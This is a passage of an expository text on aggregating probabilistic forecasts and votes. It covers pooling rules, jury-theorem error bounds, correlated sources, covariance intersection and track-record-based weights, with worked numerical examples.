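Sources may also report probabilities. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of these probabilities, as DeGroot's model does in each round. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted average of their log-odds instead. In both methods, the weights add up to 1. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 90% and another gives it 30%, and an agent weights them equally. Linear pooling gives 60%. Logarithmic pooling gives odds of √(9 × 3/7), or about 1.96, which is a probability of about 66%.

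The two methods also behave differently when the question changes. Suppose the forecasters see a barometer reading that is four times as likely before rain as before a dry day. Or suppose they split rain into light and heavy, the first giving 80% and 10% and the second 10% and 20%, and the agent pools each option separately. (Logarithmic pooling then rescales the results to add up to 100%.)

| Probability of rain | Linear | Logarithmic |
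|---|---|---|
| Pool the original forecasts | 60% | 66% |
| Pool light and heavy rain separately, then add | 60% | 62% |
| Pool, then take the barometer into account | 86% | 89% |
| Take the barometer into account, then pool | 80% | 89% |

Linear pooling preserves sums of probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on how finely the forecasters divide up the possibilities. Logarithmic pooling preserves Bayesian updating, so forecasters can update on shared evidence before or after pooling and get the same result. The second property matters more for an agent that expects a stream of new evidence.

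Neither method is best if the forecasters start from the same prior and each has independent evidence. Bayes' rule then tells the agent to start from the prior odds $O_0$ and multiply by the amount each forecaster's evidence has shifted them:

$$O=O_0\prod_i\frac{O_i}{O_0}.$$

Here $O_i$ is forecaster $i$'s stated odds. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) notes that in this setting the agent needs only the prior and the stated probabilities. For the two rain forecasts, a prior of 50% gives a combined probability of 79%. A prior of 20% gives 94%, because the second forecaster's 30% is then also evidence for rain.

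The formula resolves Christensen's puzzle about two peers who are 92% and 91% confident in a claim. If both started at 50% and found independent evidence, the claim is 99% likely, and averaging would discard most of what they learned. If both started at 95%, each has found independent evidence against the claim, and it is only 86% likely. Averaging makes more sense when the peers have seen the same evidence, because multiplying would count it twice.

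This formula has no separate reliability weights. A poorly informed forecaster whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, will stay close to the prior and have little effect. Dietrich, who extends the weighted-voting result from votes to degrees of belief, finds this case particularly appealing because the agent needs no competence parameters. However, overconfident forecasters give probabilities that are too extreme, so the formula gives them too much influence.

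### How quickly the error falls

Adding up the exact error of the best rule means going through every pattern of votes, which is impractical for large panels. Berend and Kontorovich bound the error using a single number that they call the committee potential:

$$\Phi=\sum_i\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

On average, the correct answer receives half the total weight plus $\Phi$. The agent errs only when chance wipes out that lead, and Berend and Kontorovich prove that

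$$\frac{3}{4\left[1+e^{2\Phi+4\sqrt{\Phi}}\right]}\;\le\;P(\text{error})\;\le\;e^{-\Phi/2}.$$

The error of the best rule therefore tends to zero exactly when the potential grows without limit. For small panels, the bounds are too loose to be much use. The five sources have a potential of 1.88, for which the bounds place the error between 0.007% and 39%, while the actual error is 7.3%. Kontorovich and Avital's later bounds narrow this range to between 3.4% and 17% and also cover uneven prior odds.

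The potential is more useful for comparing sources. A source of reliability 0.6 contributes 0.04, one of 0.9 contributes 0.88 and one of 0.99 contributes 2.25. As a source's reliability approaches 1, its contribution grows without limit, so one excellent source can bring the error close to zero however many weak ones are present. Under simple majority, that source would have only one vote. Near one half, the contribution is roughly four times the square of the source's edge over chance, so an agent needs about four times as many sources if their edge is halved.

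Even this comparison is rough. The potential equates 22 sources of reliability 0.6 with one of reliability 0.9, but it takes around forty for their majority to be right 90% of the time. The upper bound is close to the true value when there are many weak sources, and the lower bound is close when there is a single excellent one. Berend and Kontorovich conclude that no bound based on the potential alone can close the gap between the two. They also study the case where the agent has to estimate the reliabilities, which makes guarantees much harder to obtain.

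### The margin as evidence

All these error rates describe a panel before it votes. Once the votes are in, the agent knows more. Sasahara and colleagues consider fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right on 93.8% of questions, if a coin flip settles ties. After an 8–6 vote, however, the majority is only 84.5% likely to be right. With equal reliabilities and even prior odds, a lead of $d$ votes makes the leading answer correct with probability

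$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}},$$

which is the log-odds rule again, with a total weight of $d$ times $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The figure of 93.8% is an average over every possible split:

| Split | How often it occurs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7–7 | 6.2% | 50% (coin flip) |
| 8–6 | 14.9% | 84.5% |
| 9–5 | 20.3% | 96.7% |
| 10–4 | 23.0% | 99.4% |
| 11–3 or wider | 35.5% | Over 99.8% |

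Nearly 90% of the panel's errors come from the 21% of questions on which it splits 7–7 or 8–6. An agent that can recheck only some answers should start with those.

Close votes are rare in this panel, but at least two advisers take each side on 95% of questions, which is slightly more often than the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues call this visible dissent. As a panel grows, the probabilities of visible dissent and of a correct majority both approach 100%. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like $(2\sqrt{p(1-p)})^n$, and the chance of no visible dissent roughly like $p^n$. These rates are equal at a reliability of 0.8. Below that level, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, starting at six advisers for a reliability of 0.6 and fourteen for 0.7. At 0.8 or above, it never does. The two events usually occur together, so a panel doesn't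 become less accurate when visible dissent becomes the more likely of the two.

As with Condorcet's theorem, an average reliability can mislead. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if the advisers' 70% is an average over equal numbers of hard questions (51%) and easy ones (89%), the majority of fourteen is right only 76% of the time.

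## Proofs for sources that share errors

Suppose the three weaker sources in the five-source problem are really one source under three names, so they always give the same answer. Each is still right 60% of the time, but together they form a majority on every question, so the accuracy of majority rule drops from 87.7% to 60%. With log-odds weights, accuracy only falls from 92.7% to 91.8%, because three votes worth 0.41 each can't outvote two good sources that agree.

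Log-odds weights can also fail badly when some sources are copies of each other. A source of reliability 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, while three copies of a source of reliability 0.7 have a combined weight of 2.54. An agent that uses these weights always follows the copies and is right 70% of the time, but it would be right 80% of the time if it ignored them.

The individual records stay the same in both examples. When errors overlap, a source's weight also has to depend on what the other sources already contribute. A mediocre source with its own evidence should therefore get more weight than a second copy of an excellent source, which should get none.

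Bayes' rule still gives the best answer if the agent knows how likely each complete pattern of votes is under each possible truth. With even prior odds,

$$\text{odds on yes}=\frac{P(\text{whole pattern of votes}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{whole pattern of votes}\mid\text{no})}.$$

Independence allowed the agent to split these probabilities into one factor per source. Without it, the agent must estimate a probability for every pattern, and fifteen sources can produce 32,768 patterns, too many to estimate from any realistic record. Much of the theory therefore uses a cruder measure, the correlation between two sources' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if equally reliable sources always err together.

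### The effective number of votes

Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If $N$ sources all have reliability $p$, each score has variance $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between pairs of sources. The variance of the share of correct votes is the sum of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, which average $\rho\sigma^2$, divided by $N^2$:

$$\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

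With $n$ independent sources, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, credit to a 1965 work by Kish:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}=\frac{1}{\rho+(1-\rho)/N}.$$

The second form shows that the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, because $(1-\rho)/N$ is never negative.

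| Sources | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.67 |
| 15 | 6.25 | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.98 |
| Limit | 10 | 3.33 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources are worth less than two independent ones.

The formula assumes that the sources are equally reliable and have equal votes. Even then, it is exact only for the variance of the vote share. It is a rough guide to how often the majority is right, because it doesn't account for which questions the shared errors fall on.

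Fortuna and Bertalanič show where the correlation comes from when sources err independently on any given question. If $p_k$ is each source's chance of being right on question $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these chances, then

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

In this model the correlation measures only how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose every source is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 65% on the other half. Or suppose every source is right 85% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 35% on the rest. In both cases the average reliability is 80% and the correlation is 0.14, so there are at most 7.1 effective votes. With seven independent sources of 80% reliability, the majority would be right 96.7% of the time.

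But a very large panel would be right on almost every question in the first case and on only 90% in the second, where the majority is nearly always wrong about the hard tenth of questions. In the second case, accuracy peaks at 91.2% with eleven sources and falls slightly as more are added. An agent that knows only the low correlation of 0.14 can't tell which case it faces.

A high correlation is more informative than a low one because it limits how much voting can change accuracy. On two-option questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that the accuracy of a very large panel can't differ from that of a single source by more than $2\bar p(1-\bar p)(1-\rho)$, where $\bar p$ is the average reliability and $\rho$ is the correlation. With an average reliability of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.8, about what they measured among repeated answers from the same language model, voting can add at most 9.6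 percentage points.

### Common causes

Questions usually vary in difficulty because something affects all the sources at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat, which are irrelevant to the answer but can impair everyone's judgement. The resulting correlation between sources is usually positive. For example, if one juror is right, the witnesses were probably honest, which makes the other jurors more likely to be right too.

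Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the truth itself can have the same effect. If guilt is easier to recognize than innocence, all jurors do better when the defendant is guilty, so their errors are correlated across trials even if the jurors have nothing else in common. Conditional independence, as defined at the start, allows for this because it holds the true answer fixed, but it doesn't allow for a misleading witness.

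If we also hold every common cause fixed, independence becomes believable again, but it again conflicts with the jury theorem's other premise, that each juror is right more than half the time. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. In trials with such evidence, a juror will rarely be right, and perhaps only when not paying attention.

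| What is held fixed | Independent errors | Jurors right more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| The true answer | Implausible | Plausible |
| The true answer and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

They instead use a weaker premise, which they call tendency to competence. Jurors may be worse than a coin flip on some questions, but questions on which their reliability exceeds one half by any given margin must be at least as common as questions on which it falls short by the same margin. For instance, reliabilities of 0.7 must be at least as common as reliabilities of 0.3. If errors are also independent once the common causes are fixed, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group toward a limit, which is below 1 unless jurors are better than a coin flip on every question.

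The proof works by pairing questions. When a panel grows, its majority gains exactly as much accuracy on a question that sources get right 70% of the time as it loses on one they get right 30% of the time, so any surplus of favourable questions produces a net gain. The panel whose sources are right 85% of the time on most questions and 35% on the rest breaks the condition because it has no 65% questions to offset the 35% ones, so its accuracy can fall after the eleventh source.

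Dietrich and Spiekermann also use the theorem to defend discussion among jurors, which the classical view treats as a threat to independence. In their version, whatever the jurors tell one another becomes part of the common evidence, which the independence premise already holds fixed. Discussion also ideally makes each juror more likely to be right.

### When unanimity lowers confidence

The votes themselves can be a sign that a common cause has misled everyone. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) begins with a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in the clay identifies the right country 70% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and these test positive for Britain 90% of the time wherever they were made.

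The pot is 95% likely to be British after five positive results in a row, 90% after ten, and only 62% after twenty. An uncontaminated British pot would test positive twenty times in a row less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 12% for a contaminated pot. After twenty positives, contamination is therefore the more likely explanation, and a contaminated pot could have come from either country.

Gunn and colleagues then apply the model to police line-ups. Using experiments on eyewitnesses, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. Occasionally the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and every witness then has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially 50% likely to be guilty, unanimous identifications give these probabilities of guilt:

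| Witnesses, all agreeing | No biased line-ups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% likely. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

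Some disagreement among witnesses strengthens the case against the suspect. If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt is 58.5% when all ten witnesses pick the suspect, 82% when nine do and 97% when eight do. Fixed positive weights cannot reproduce this pattern, because under them an extra vote for guilt always raises the total.

A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, criticises the paper for having no data on actual line-ups and suggests that the result may depend heavily on an independence assumption. The exact numbers do depend on the model, which treats bias as all or nothing and assumes that a biased line-up carries no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues show that relaxing such assumptions changes the results in the pot example. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, the probability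 would settle at 80%. If the test kept a little accuracy on contaminated pots, confidence would fall for a while and then rise again towards certainty.

Even with these changes, an agent should be cautious about reporting extreme odds when its sources agree. Ten agreeing sources of reliability 0.7 would give odds of about 4,800 to 1 if they were independent, but an agent shouldn't report odds that high if there is a 1% chance that all ten took their answer from the same faulty database.

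### Weights for correlated estimates

For numerical estimates, the agent can build the overlap into the weights. Suppose two unbiased sources have error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and their errors have covariance $c=\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$. If the first gets weight $a$ and the second $1-a$, the variance of the combined error is

$$a^2\sigma_1^2+(1-a)^2\sigma_2^2+2a(1-a)c.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

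$$a=\frac{\sigma_2^2-c}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2c},\qquad \text{combined variance}=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2-c^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2c}.$$

When $c=0$, these are the inverse-variance weights. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the version for several quantities at once, which engineers call the Bar-Shalom–Campo formulas.

In the earlier example, one thermometer reads 72 degrees with a typical error of 2 degrees, and the other reads 68 with a typical error of 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the covariance is 1.2. The less accurate thermometer then gets a weight of −0.2/2.6, or about −0.08, and the other gets 1.08. The best estimate is 67.7 degrees, which is lower than either reading.

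The less accurate thermometer gets a negative weight because it tends to exaggerate the error the two share. When it reads higher than the other, the shared error has probably pushed both readings up, so the better reading needs a small downward correction. The weight is negative whenever the correlation between the errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which is 0.5 here.

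With the correction, the typical error is 0.99 degrees, barely below the 1 degree of the better thermometer alone. Ignoring the correlation has a larger effect. The inverse-variance weights of 0.8 and 0.2 now give a typical error of 1.09 degrees, while the formula for independent errors gives 0.89. The agent would therefore be more confident in its estimate than in the better thermometer's reading, even though the estimate is less accurate.

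Negative weights are also sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. If the true correlation is 0.6 and an agent estimates it from twenty past comparisons, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The weight on the less accurate thermometer would then range from 0.14 to −0.33, and at both extremes the combined estimate is worse than the better thermometer alone. The weights are even more sensitive when the sources are nearly interchangeable. For typical errors of 1 and 1.1, the weight on the second source drops from 0.04 to −1.44 as the correlation rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

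A negative weight also harms the estimate if the source changes. If someone repaired the less accurate thermometer so that it no longer shared the other's error, its corrected readings would still push the estimate in the wrong direction. Setting the weight to zero would have reduced the agent's accuracy by less than 1%. With fifteen sources, the agent must estimate 105 correlations, so errors of this kind have many more chances to occur.

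### Reports that circulate

Agents can create correlation by talking to one another. Suppose two agents hold the same estimate, with a variance of 1, and each sends it to the other. If both treat the incoming report as independent, the inverse-variance formula gives each a new variance of 1/(1+1), or 0.5. Each further exchange halves the variance again, so after ten exchanges it is 1/1,024, even though the estimate hasn't changed and neither agent has learned anything.

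The agents' false confidence becomes harmful when new evidence arrives. A new independent measurement with a variance of 1 should get half the weight, but after ten exchanges the agents would give it about 0.1%. Forsling and colleagues simulated a milder case, in which two vehicles track a van and repeatedly exchange estimates of its position. When the vehicles ignored the overlap, the fused estimate overshot as the van turned at a junction, because its calculated uncertainty had become too small for new measurements to correct it properly.

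In practice the overlap is rarely total. If one agent combines private evidence $A$ with a shared report $G$, and another combines private evidence $B$ with the same report, treating their conclusions as independent counts $G$ twice. An agent could correct for this if every report carried a full list of the evidence behind it, but Forsling and colleagues argue that keeping such lists quickly becomes impossible in a large network. Agents' estimates can also become correlated without any exchange of information. Two trackers that both expect the van to drive straight on will make similar errors when it turns.

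Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that independence routinely fails in multi-agent systems. In experiments that Sasahara and colleagues cite, people often treat correlated signals as independent, so they are not a dependable check.

### Covariance intersection

Engineers who combine sensor data have a rule for cases where the overlap is unknown. Noack, Sijs and colleagues credit it to Julier and Uhlmann, who introduced it in 1997 as covariance intersection. For two estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ with error covariance matrices $P_1$ and $P_2$ (plain variances if there is only one quantity), the rule is

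$$P^{-1}=\omega P_1^{-1}+(1-\omega)P_2^{-1},\qquad x=P\left[\omega P_1^{-1}x_1+(1-\omega)P_2^{-1}x_2\right].$$

The agent chooses $\omega$ between 0 and 1 to make $P$ as small as possible, for example by minimizing the sum of the variances. The formula for independent errors is the same except that it gives both terms a weight of 1. Because the weights here add up to 1, fusing two copies of an estimate with a variance of 1 gives a variance of 1, however often the agents exchange them.

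The rule is safe because the variance it reports is never smaller than the true one. For a single quantity the proof is short. The true variance is largest when the errors are perfectly correlated, and it then equals

$$P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{\sigma_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_2}\right)^2\le P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_2^2}\right)=P.$$

The inequality holds because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Forsling and colleagues prove the same result for several quantities.

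The rule loses precision. With variances of 1 and 4, the best choice is $\omega=1$, which keeps the better estimate and discards the other. If the errors were independent, combining the estimates would reduce the variance to 0.8. *State Estimation* (2026) describes such results as pessimistic, because the rule treats all the data as totally correlated and can't use any independent information they contain.

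The rule is more useful when sources have different strengths. Suppose one radar locates a ship with a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another has a variance of 4 from east to west and 1 from north to south. Covariance intersection gives an upper bound of 1.6 on the variance along each axis, for a total of 3.2 compared with 5 for either radar alone. If the errors were independent, the variance could be reduced to 0.8 along each axis. The agent could instead take each radar's better coordinate, with a variance of 1 along each axis, but if those two errors were perfectly correlated, the variance along a diagonal could reach 2, whereas the covariance intersection bound of 1.6 holds in every direction.

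Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, prove that no rule gives a tighter guaranteed bound than covariance intersection for two estimates whose correlation is unknown. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection isn't necessarily the best rule. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, extend the optimality proof to two linear estimates that each cover only some of the quantities. They add that an agent with some knowledge of how the errors are related may be able to use a less cautious rule.

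For normally distributed errors, covariance intersection is the same as logarithmic pooling with weights $\omega$ and $1-\omega$. Both avoid counting shared evidence twice.

Covariance intersection's safety guarantee holds even when the overlap between the sources' errors is unknown, but only if no source understates its variance. If a source with a true variance of 4 reports 0.1, and the other correctly reports 1, the method uses only the first source's estimate, which is the worse of the two.

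## Proofs for reliabilities estimated from a track record

A source's score on past questions depends on luck as well as reliability. If three sources of reliability 0.6 each answer ten questions, there is about a 13% chance that at least one gets nine or ten right. Suppose one of them gets nine right and the others six. The obvious way to weight them is to put each source's observed share of correct answers into the log-odds formula. For a source with $k$ right answers out of $m$, this gives the plug-in weight:

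$$\ln\frac{k/m}{1-k/m}=\ln\frac{k}{m-k}.$$

The lucky source gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each, so the agent follows the lucky source on every question. It is right 60% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 90%. A simple majority would be right 64.8% of the time.

A perfect score is more harmful because it makes the source's weight infinite. No number of other sources can then outvote that source, even if its whole record is one correct answer. If two sources with perfect scores disagree, the total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Perfect scores are common on short records. In the five-source problem, with two sources of reliability 0.9 and three of 0.6, at least one source gets ten out of ten 58% of the time.

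Bad luck can also give a better-than-chance source a negative plug-in weight. A source of reliability 0.6 gets a negative weight if it answers four or fewer of ten questions correctly, which happens 17% of the time.

### No best rule

When reliabilities are known, one rule is at least as accurate as any other, but Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule based on track records is best for every possible set of reliabilities.

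No rule for weighting sources by their track records is best for every set of reliabilities. If three sources each have reliability 0.6, the best rule is to follow the majority on every question. Any record can occur by chance, so a rule that is best for this group must follow the majority whatever the records show. But if the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best rule is always to follow the first source, even when the other two disagree with it. An agent must therefore either accept some loss in one case to do well in another, or assume in advance that some reliabilities are more likely than others.

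### Cautious weights for short records

For short records, Berend and Kontorovich return to the simpler weight that can fail when one source is nearly perfect, now calculated from a source's score:

$$\frac{k}{m}-\frac12.$$

This weight is a straight-line approximation of the log-odds curve near one half, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect decisions. It can never exceed 0.5, so a source with a perfect record gets only 25% more weight than one that was right nine times out of ten. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) suggests the same kind of linear weight to prevent a source with a short record from getting unbounded weight.

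The cautious weight deals with extreme scores better than with ordinary luck. In the opening example, it gives the lucky source 0.4 and the others 0.1 each, so the lucky source still decides every question.

For the five-source problem, one can calculate the accuracy of cautious weights exactly by averaging over all possible records.

| Past questions per source | Accuracy with cautious weights |
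|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% |
| 3 | 85.4% |
| 5 | 88.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% |
| Reliabilities known | 92.7% |

Equal votes give 87.7% accuracy, so cautious weights do worse than equal votes after three questions and better after five. Plug-in weights need more than five questions to beat equal votes. After five, their accuracy is about 77% if conflicts between infinite weights count as errors, or about 85% if the agent settles those conflicts with a coin flip.

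The loss after one question comes from negative weights, which reverse the vote of every source that got its only question wrong. For a source of reliability 0.6, the vote after any reversal is correct with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The agent would need about 1,700 such sources for 95% accuracy, compared with about 65 if it took a majority vote. An agent with good reason to think that all its sources beat chance should therefore start from equal votes and let a short record change them only slightly.

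Berend and Kontorovich prove that with cautious weights and $n$ independent sources,

$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\left[-\frac8n\left(\sum_i\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)^2\right].$$

The bound holds even with one past question per source, but it depends on the true reliabilities $p_i$, so the agent can't evaluate it. It also shows what the agent loses by being cautious, because even a perfect source adds only a quarter to the sum.

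### How long a record the plug-in weight needs

The plug-in weight approaches the true log-odds weight as the record grows. Berend and Kontorovich show that all $n$ weights are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if every source's record satisfies

$$m\,\min(p_i,1-p_i)\ge\frac{3\ln(4n/\delta)}{\tilde\varepsilon^{\,2}},\qquad \tilde\varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt{1+4\varepsilon}-1}{4}.$$

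The number of sources matters little here because it appears only inside a logarithm. Reliability matters much more, because a very reliable source makes few mistakes and its weight depends on how few. An agent needs about ten times as many questions to estimate the weight of a source with reliability 0.99 as that of a source with reliability 0.9.

To get all five weights within 0.5 of their true values with 95% probability, the condition requires about 5,400 questions from each good source and 1,300 from each weaker one. These numbers are sufficient but much larger than necessary. A normal approximation suggests a few hundred questions would be enough. Good decisions can require even fewer, since many different sets of weights lead to the same decisions.

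The agent doesn't know the true reliabilities, so it can't check this condition either. Berend and Kontorovich therefore give a second guarantee that uses only observed scores. The agent chooses a risk level $\delta$ no smaller than $\sum_i 1/\sqrt{m_i}$, where $m_i$ is the length of source $i$'s record. It then checks whether

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{k_i}{m_i}-\frac12\right)\ln\frac{k_i}{m_i-k_i}\ge 2\ln\frac2\delta.$$

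If the panel passes, the agent uses plug-in weights. Otherwise it makes no decision or uses cautious weights. The probability that the panel passes and the agent then errs is at most $\delta$. The rule allows infinite weights, which are harmless when a source really is almost perfect.

The test is very demanding for a small panel. With five sources and a risk level of 5%, every source needs a record of 10,000 questions, and the sum must reach 7.4. The five sources' true total is 1.88, so they would fail with accurate estimates. Passing also does not mean that the agent is 95% likely to be right. If panels rarely pass, a large share of those that do could still lead to errors without breaking the guarantee.

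### The Bayesian weight

An agent can instead start with a view about which reliabilities are likely. Berend and Kontorovich describe this view with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They act like $\alpha$ correct and $\beta$ incorrect answers that the source gave before its record began. After $k$ right answers out of $m$, the source's expected reliability is $(\alpha+k)/(\alpha+\beta+m)$, and its weight is

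$$\ln\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$, every reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start.

| Record | Plug-in | Cautious | Bayesian ($\alpha=\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 0.4 | 1.61 |
| 10 of 10 | ∞ | 0.5 | 2.40 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 0.4 | 2.11 |
| 100 of 100 | ∞ | 0.5 | 4.62 |

Only the Bayesian weight distinguishes a source that was right nine times out of ten from one that was right ninety times out of a hundred. Berend and Kontorovich prove that no rule based on the votes and records is more accurate on average than voting with Bayesian weights, provided that the sources' reliabilities vary independently in the way the agent assumed. As a source's record grows, its Bayesian weight approaches the true log-odds weight. They leave finding a useful bound on the Bayesian rule's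 error rate, averaged over possible records, as an open problem.

The choice of prior can decide the outcome. In the opening example, the lucky source still outweighs the other two combined when $\alpha=\beta=1$, by 1.61 to 0.67. With $\alpha=14$ and $\beta=6$, a fairly firm prior belief that sources are right about 70% of the time, the lucky source would get 1.19 and the others 0.69 each. The agent would then follow the majority, which is the best rule for these sources.

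Berend and Kontorovich compared the weights in simulations with five sources, averaging over 100,000 trials. In one setting, they chose reliabilities of 0.5025, 0.5074, 0.7368, 0.7728 and 0.9997 to make linear weights perform as badly as possible compared with the best rule. On very short records, the Bayesian weight did best and the plug-in weight did worse than the cautious one. With about 13 or more past questions, the plug-in weight beat both.

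The plug-in weight overtook the Bayesian weight so early because the best rule here is to follow the nearly perfect source, and an infinite weight does that. After 13 questions, there is only about a 5% chance that another source also has a perfect score. The Bayesian weight for the best source was still too low, because a prior with $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives little probability to a reliability as high as 0.9997.

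In another setting, the simulation drew each reliability at random between 0 and 1, matching the Bayesian prior. The Bayesian weight was then best at every record length, and the plug-in weight took about 60 questions to overtake the cautious one. Simple majority was right only half the time, because half the sources were worse than chance. The crossover point therefore depends heavily on the sources, so neither 13 nor 60 questions is a general threshold.

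### The cost of imperfect estimates

In *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied estimates that are right on average. They assume that sources rated 0.7, for example, have true reliabilities that average 0.7. If the true reliabilities also vary independently, the accuracy the agent calculates from its estimates equals its expected accuracy. The proof is simple because a source's chance of being right on one question is its expected reliability.

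Raw scores don't meet this condition. If 40% of sources have reliability 0.9 and the rest 0.6, those that score ten out of ten have an average reliability of 0.89, not 1.0. Bayesian estimates meet the condition if the prior is right.

Knowing the exact reliabilities would still help. Suppose one source is equally likely to have a reliability of 0.9 or 0.5, and two others have a reliability of 0.7. An agent that knows only the first source's average of 0.7 should follow the majority and will be right 78.4% of the time. If it knew the first source's exact reliability, it would follow that source at 0.9 and ignore it at 0.5, and its average accuracy would rise to 80%.

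Bai and colleagues bound this kind of gain. If each true reliability lies within $\delta_i$ of its estimate $\hat p_i$, and the agent's calculated accuracy is $A$, then knowing the true values can add at most

$$(1-A)\left[1-\prod_i\left(1-\frac{\delta_i}{2(1-\hat p_i)}\right)\right].$$

Their running example has four sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, which give an accuracy of 84.5%. If each estimate is off by up to 0.05, the bound is 5 percentage points. Even when every true reliability is equally likely to be 0.05 above or below its estimate, the actual gain is only about 0.6 points. Estimates this precise require a few hundred past questions per source, so the result gives little assurance to an agent with ten per source.

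Bai and colleagues suggest, based on numerical results for the same four sources, that overestimating a source's reliability tends to do more harm than underestimating it. Three sources of reliability 0.6 show the same pattern. Rating one of them at 0.7 makes the decision depend on it alone and lowers accuracy by 4.8 points, while rating it at 0.51 leaves accuracy unchanged. But underestimating can do more harm when the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Rating the best source at 0.99 then leaves accuracy unchanged, while rating it at 0.6 cuts accuracy from 90% to 79%.

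### Several reports from one source

The Bayesian weight is designed for one new report per source. If a source gives several reports on the same question, its unknown reliability links them, because it affects how far each one can be trusted.

Take the source that is equally likely to have a reliability of 0.9 or 0.5. Suppose it gives two "yes" reports whose errors are independent once its reliability is fixed, such as two separate readings from one instrument. With even prior odds, the probability of two "yes" reports is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 if the answer is yes and (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13 if it is no. The answer is therefore yes with probability 0.53/0.66, or 80%. Treating the reports as two independent votes of reliability 0.7 would give 84%. In general, the odds after $r$ matching reports are

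$$\frac{E[p^r]}{E[(1-p)^r]},$$

where $E$ is the average over the possible reliabilities. With one report, only the expected reliability matters, but with more, the spread of possible reliabilities matters as well.

| Matching reports | All from one source | Each from a different source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 84% |
| 3 | 87% | 93% |
| 5 | 95% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 99.98% |

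Copies of one source have the same problem. If three accounts run the same program, their reliabilities are the same unknown number, and the agent should also combine their track records. If the copies tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions, the agent must discount their agreement further.

Hartmann and Bovens (2001) show that several positive results can sometimes support a hypothesis more when they come from one instrument than when they come from different ones. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being perfect and otherwise gives a positive result at random 20% of the time. If a hypothesis is initially 50% likely, two positives from one such instrument make it 88% likely, while one positive from each of two instruments makes it 84% likely. A random instrument rarely gives two positives in a row, so a repeated positive is good evidence that the instrument works.

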